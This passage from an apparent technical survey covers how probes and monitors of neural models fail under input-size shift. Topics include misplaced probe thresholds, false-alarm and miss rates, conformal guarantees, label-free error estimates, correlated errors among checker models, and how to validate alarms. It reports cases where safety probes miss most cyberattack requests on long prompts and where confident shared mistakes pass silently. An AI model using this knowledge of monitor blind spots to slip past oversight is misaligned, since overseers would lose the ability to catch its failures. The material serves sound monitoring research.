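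So the activations still separated present digits from absent ones, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. The paper explains that the best cutoff moves because the grid contains more digits as it fills. The scores must also have moved, because if they had stayed the same, a cutoff that separated the two groups perfectly would still do so, however many digits were present.

Suppose a probe gives a score of 4 to a digit that is present and −4 to one that is absent, with the cutoff at 0. On a fuller grid, both scores drop by 10, to −6 and −14. The probe now classifies every digit as absent, so if 95% of them are present, its accuracy is 5%. But present digits still score higher than absent ones, and moving the cutoff to −10 restores the accuracy to 100%.

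The model completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly, although someone who saw only the falling accuracy would conclude that it had lost track of the grid.

### Telling a wrong threshold from a lost state

With a simulator, a tester can find out which has happened:

1. Choose one larger size and collect new problems with their true states. Split the problems into two halves.
2. Run the old probe unchanged, and calculate its accuracy and AUROC at this size alone.
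3. Keep the probe's weights, choose a new cutoff on one half, and test it on the other.
4. If that fails, refit the whole probe on the first half and test it on the second.

| AUROC of the old probe | New cutoff | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works | Works | The state is intact and the threshold was wrong |
| Low | Fails | Works | The activations encode the state differently |
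| Low | Fails | Fails | The state is lost, or this kind of probe can't read it |

Step 2 should test each grid size separately. In the invented example, the AUROC is 1.0 on each grid. If a tester pools equal numbers of present and absent digits from both, a present digit on the fuller grid (−6) scores below an absent one on the emptier grid (−4), and the AUROC drops to 0.75. The tester should also calculate accuracy separately for present and absent digits. When 95% of digits are present, a probe that always answers "present" is right 95% of the time without using any information from the activations.

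If the refitted probe fails too, a tester should try other layers and a non-linear probe before concluding that the state is lost. In a game or puzzle with fixed rules, the input determines the state exactly, so poor readings can't be due to missing information in the input. Noisy data may not contain enough information to determine the state. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the share of variation that a probe explained in one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on shifted data. The representation could have degraded, or the new data could have revealed less about the quantity, so the paper adjusts probe scores for how predictable the quantity is in each dataset.

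If the refitted probe works, the tester should still compare it with the same kind of probe on an untrained network, as with Othello-GPT.

The researchers tested whether the Sudoku model also used the state it encoded. They edited the activations to indicate that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell the model was about to fill. This changed the model's top choice in about 99% of cases. But they made these edits at the end of the clues, where the old cutoff still worked. Repeating them late in the puzzle, or on inputs larger than those in training, would show whether the model still relies on the state in those cases.

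## Setting an alarm threshold and deciding what to do when it fires

Whoever installs a monitor has to choose a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. AUROC doesn't show which threshold to choose, because it measures ranking across all of them. A working monitor uses only one, so *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors of unfamiliar situations, also reports how many false alarms each detector raises at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

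Suppose a model fails on 500 of 10,000 inputs. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of correct answers gives 450 true alarms and 475 false ones, and leaves 50 failures silent. Fewer than half of its alarms are right because the model gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

These rates can change a great deal on larger inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used short prompts to set the thresholds of probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to short requests.

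| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

With a false-alarm rate of 13.6%, the monitor in the example would raise about 1,290 false alarms along with its 450 true ones, so 26% of its alarms would be right. With a rate of 82.1%, it would raise about 7,800 false alarms, and 5% of its alarms would be right. If it missed 87.9% of failures and raised no false alarms, it would catch about 60 of the 500 failures, and someone who watched only the number of alarms might think the model had improved.

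A probe that uses the highest token score is more likely to raise a false alarm on longer inputs. If 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts trigger a false alarm and token scores are independent, then 63% of harmless 100,000-token prompts will trigger one. Averaging the scores instead dilutes the signal from a short attack.

Averages have another problem, which Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out for detectors of AI-written text. Suppose a threshold gives a false-alarm rate of α at length *n*₀, and the average score of human text doesn't depend on length. At length *n*, the rate is approximately

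α(*n*) = 1 − Φ(*z* √(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. Scores of shorter texts vary more, so more of them cross the threshold. For a threshold set to 5% at 200 tokens, the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, and a detector called Binoculars had a measured rate of 29.4%. For another detector the rate fell to 1.0%, because its average score for human text was lower on short passages. At 800 tokens, the formula gives about 0.05%, so the threshold is higher than it needs to be and misses cases that a lower one would catch.

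The share of failures also changes with input size. If it rises from 5% to 50% and the monitor's rates stay the same, the monitor raises 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones. Almost every alarm is now correct, but the monitor misses 500 failures instead of 50.

Whether an alarm is worth checking depends on how the harm from a missed failure compares with the burden of a check. If the harm is ten times as great, checking is worthwhile when more than 10% of alarms are right. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that familiar data are enough to set a false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against missed cases also requires examples of unfamiliar data.

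### The conformal guarantee and its assumption

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets a threshold with a guarantee that holds even for a bad model. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe the general method. For the colour of one ball in the swapping puzzle, it could work like this:

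1. Take 99 puzzles with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right colour.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold, *q*. With *n* puzzles and a permitted miss rate of α, this is number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new puzzle, return every colour whose score is at most *q*.

The set then contains the right colour at least 90% of the time. The only assumption is that the 99 puzzles and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new puzzle's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below *q*.

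A monitor could accept an answer when the set contains exactly one colour and raise an alarm otherwise. But the guarantee applies to all inputs together, not to the accepted ones alone. If 700 of 1,000 sets contain a single colour, all 100 permitted misses could be among them, which would make 14% of the accepted answers wrong.

The same ranking can limit false alarms directly. A tester collects the monitor's scores on 99 correct answers and raises an alarm when a new score would rank among the top five of all 100. At most 5% of correct answers from the same source will trigger the alarm. This limit doesn't measure how many failures the alarm catches.

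A change in size breaks exchangeability, because scores on larger inputs follow a different distribution. Suppose the right colour's score is at most *q* in 90% of short puzzles but only 40% of long ones. If 80% of new puzzles are long, the set contains the right colour only half the time.

Whether the user notices the failure depends on the model's confidence. The ball-swapping transformer was always right at 2 to 10 swaps, so *q* could be as low as 0.05. If it then gave every colour 20% at forty swaps, every score would be 0.8, the set would be empty, and the alarm would go off. If it instead gave a wrong colour 97%, the set would contain only that colour and the alarm would not go off.

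The guarantee can fail even when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) set thresholds for eight small language models, then changed only the numerical precision and the softmax temperature. On one multiple-choice dataset, average coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) was 0.902 with matching settings and 0.639 with mismatched ones. The lowest coverage was 0.508. A tester therefore has to recalibrate after changing how the model runs.

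*Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the guarantee can hold for models that label nodes if the calibration and test nodes belong to one fixed graph. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the scores drift further as more nodes join a graph.

### Reweighting, or a separate threshold for each size

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee for some shifts by weighting the calibration scores. Each input's weight *w* is how common such inputs are in the new data divided by how common they are in the calibration data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration puzzles are short and 100 are long, but half the new puzzles are long. A short puzzle then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a long one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

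They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because a few heavily weighted points strongly influence the result. The effective number of calibration points is roughly (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which is only 360 for the 1,000 puzzles.

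The method requires the right weights, which a tester may have to estimate from unlabelled inputs. It also assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, as it does in a game with fixed rules. Finally, every kind of new input must also occur in the calibration data. *KMM-CP* (2026) makes the same assumption, which size shift usually violates. If no calibration puzzle has more than 20 swaps, there are no scores to reweight for puzzles with 40. The correct weight for such an input is infinite, so the method would return every possible answer, which is safe but useless. An estimated weight may be too small to have this effect.

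A tester with a simulator can avoid weights by generating labelled inputs at every size and setting a threshold for each size. Janga and Zhan did the equivalent with text, setting a separate threshold for each combination of six text lengths and three detectors. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the average rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% in all 18 combinations. A single threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens was too coarse. With it, the detector Binoculars had a false-alarm rate of 10.6% at the short end of that range and 1.4% at the long end.

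Setting a separate threshold for each input size doesn't protect against other changes in the input. At 50 tokens, one detector's threshold produced false alarms on 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of news articles. A maze monitor may also need different thresholds for sparse and dense mazes of the same size.

### Probes that predict what a model will do

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) combined probes with a threshold of this kind. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write an explanation and then an answer, and trained a linear probe to predict that answer before the model had written anything. The probe read layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the prompt. They chose the lowest confidence threshold above which the probe's predictions matched the model's eventual answers at least 90% of the time on separate data. When the probe's confidence was below the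 threshold, the model wrote its explanation as usual.

On 27 text-classification datasets, this cut the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points and rose slightly on average. For multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May also tried training and calibrating the probe without any data from the test dataset. Computation then fell by an average of 81%, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

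They also used probes as early warnings. One predicted whether the model would refuse a request or decline to answer. It was confident enough to make a prediction for 15% to 83% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and was right more than 90% of the time. Another predicted whether the model would break the required JSON format. It never made a prediction on one of three datasets, and on another it was right only 84% of the time, below the 90% target. Probes that predicted low-confidence answers made predictions for only about 4% of inputs.

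The 84% figure is consistent with a weakness in the method. The usual conformal theorem covers all inputs, but Ashok and May wanted 90% accuracy on just the inputs where the probe makes a prediction. They picked a threshold that reached 90% on one sample, and accuracy may be lower on the next.

The probes also did slightly worse when the model wrote longer outputs (a correlation of −0.06). The correlation with input length was close to zero, but the inputs were ordinary questions of varying length, so this did not test size shift. When Ashok and May trained the probes to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, accuracy was close to guessing. Predicting what a model will answer is therefore a different task from predicting whether the answer is right, which is what a warning of failure requires.

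### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Even if alarms on single inputs are unreliable, a monitor might detect that a model has performed badly on a batch as a whole. Researchers have proposed two ways to estimate a batch's error rate without labels.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces *average thresholded confidence*, a way to estimate a model's error rate on new inputs without knowing the correct answers. The tester first measures the error rate on familiar inputs with known answers. If it is 5%, the tester finds the confidence level that 5% of the model's answers on those inputs fall below, say 70%. If 30% of answers in a new batch fall below 70% confidence, the estimated error rate for that batch is 30%. On images and text that differed from the training data, these estimates were two to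 four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The ball-swapping transformer made no errors on familiar puzzles, so those puzzles wouldn't determine the threshold. Any value below its lowest confidence on them would fit.

The other method trains the same network twice from different random starting points and counts how often the two copies disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that this rate was close to the error rate on several image datasets. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if a large ensemble of such networks is calibrated. Suppose 80% of the networks choose A and 20% choose B. If the ensemble is calibrated, A is right in 80% of such cases and B in the rest. A randomly chosen network is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the same calculation gives the rate at which two randomly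 chosen networks agree.

But that calibration often fails under shift. Jiang and colleagues found that the match roughly held between many styles of image, but not in some cases, such as from photographs to sketches. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that calibration got worse both under shift and as disagreement rose. It adds that checking calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

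Both methods can miss the same failure. In an invented example, two copies of a model each name the colour of one ball out of five, and each is wrong 80% of the time. The confidence threshold is 70%, based on errors on familiar inputs.

| What happens on long inputs | Error estimated from confidence | Error estimated from disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy guesses independently, with 20% confidence | 100% | 80% |
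| Each copy guesses independently, with 97% confidence | 0% | 80% |
| Both copies give the same answers, with 97% confidence | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows what could happen if both copies learned the same shortcut. Bahi's STAC, which relies partly on thresholded confidence, also badly overestimated accuracy on the amazon-ratings graph.

Some newer methods search for a classifier that agrees with the model on familiar data but disagrees as much as possible on new data, then use that disagreement to bound the model's error. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) improved these estimates by limiting the disagreement where old and new data overlap. But if the search misses the largest disagreement, the bound can look tighter and be wrong, according to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025).

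Garg and colleagues proved that no label-free method can estimate error rates accurately under every kind of shift, because the same familiar data and new inputs can be consistent with different right answers, and so with different error rates. In a game, the rules determine the right answers, but an estimate based only on the model's confidence doesn't use the rules.

### How often models share mistakes

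Using a different model as the checker helps less than it might seem, because models often make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Agreement among one model's repeated answers can also be misleading. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's majority answer to hard science questions was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed.

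Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In a test of 15 language models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one kind of probe, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, shared acceptance rose slightly.

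The researchers could expose some shared errors without labels by asking both models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake, but the check misses errors where both accept only the false claim. For the models' written answers, it exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. A classifier trained to find shared errors from activations had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

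### Testing the alarm on sizes it has never seen

The test of the Gemini probes is a good model for validation because the researchers used no long prompts to set the thresholds. Had they mixed lengths in both sets, the probes would have looked much better than they were. For a game or puzzle with a simulator, a similar test could go as follows:

1. Divide the inputs by size. For the ball puzzle, fit the monitor on 11 to 13 swaps, set its threshold on 14 and 15, and keep 16 to 40 for the test.
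2. Hold out whole kinds of strangeness too. If the test inputs include dense graphs, improbable histories and adversarial moves, leave one kind out of both fitting and threshold-setting, test on it, and repeat for the others.
3. Fix every threshold before looking at the test results.
4. At each size, record the error rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of failures missed.
5. For each failure, record which signals raised an alarm, including simple ones such as input length, and count the failures that none of them caught.

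The main plot should show missed failures per 1,000 inputs against input size. A monitor that misses 10% of failures lets through 5 per 1,000 inputs when the model fails 5% of the time, but 80 when it fails 80% of the time. A plot of the miss rate alone would be flat and would not show this increase. Where the model gets everything wrong, as the ball-swapping transformer did from 20 swaps onward, the tester can still measure misses but not false alarms, because there are no correct answers for the monitor to flag by mistake.

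The tester has to count the failures that every monitor misses, because multiplying the separate miss rates can give a badly wrong estimate. Gorbett and colleagues' formula also applies to misses. If two monitors each miss 20% of failures, they both miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% if the correlation is 0.5. Using both also raises the false-alarm rate, to between 5% and 10% if each has a rate of 5%.

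A small test can make the share of failures that escape the alarm look like zero. If none of 100 failures escapes, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain. Janga and Zhan's rule abstains on every text of a given length if the detector catches too few cases at that length. When they required it to catch at least half, the rule allowed verdicts for only one of the 18 combinations of detector and length, and when they required 80%, it allowed none. Because the rule ignores the individual input, it also stops confident, shared mistakes. Refusing every puzzle with more than 10 swaps would remove all the ball-swapping transformer's known errors, but it would also reject the puzzles the transformer gets right at 11 to 19 swaps.

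Splitting the input into familiar sizes can produce more correct answers. Forty swaps can be split into four blocks of ten, and a program can combine the four resulting rearrangements exactly. The model never solved a puzzle of 20 to 40 swaps in one go, but if it got each block right 99.9% of the time, it would get all four right 99.6% of the time.

Splitting works here because each block makes sense by itself. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split long texts among several copies of a language model and had another copy merge the results. On long enough inputs, weaker models working this way often beat a stronger one that read everything at once. Splitting did badly when the answer depended on links between the pieces. The merging step can also lose information. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, each copy must return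 its two smallest numbers, because the two smallest in the whole list may be in the same piece. Chess moves from the middle of a game are harder to split off, since they mean little without the board position.

Recomputing helps if the second attempt has better information. In *UT-ACA* (2026), a language model reads a reduced version of a long text, then goes back and reads more when it shows signs of uncertainty. In the reported case studies, removing an unnecessary trigger reduced the text read by about 3% and didn't change the quality of the answer. Adding a missed trigger raised quality from 16.7% to 66.7% in one case and from 8.3% to 75.0% in another, but the model had to read 37.2% and 21.7% more text, respectively. When a missed trigger lowers quality this much and an unnecessary one adds so little reading, a low threshold makes sense. Goel and colleagues found that recomputing without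 better information can break almost as many answers as it fixes.

A monitor can also pass doubtful cases to a larger model. The Gemini researchers used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. One such combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. This doesn't help with silent failures, because the probe never passes them on.

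An external simulator is the most direct check on a tracked state. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a program holds the true board, rejects illegal moves and prompts the language model to try again. The system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) also keeps the board outside the model, and the model can request the current position and a list of legal moves. This adds a rule check for each move and another model call for each retry. The rule check catches every illegal move, however confident the model is. A model that reads the true position each turn also no longer has to reconstruct it from a long history.

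The simulator computes the whole answer to the ball puzzle, so the model isn't needed. In chess, a rules program checks only whether a move is legal, so it would still accept weak legal moves like those of Mészáros and colleagues' model.
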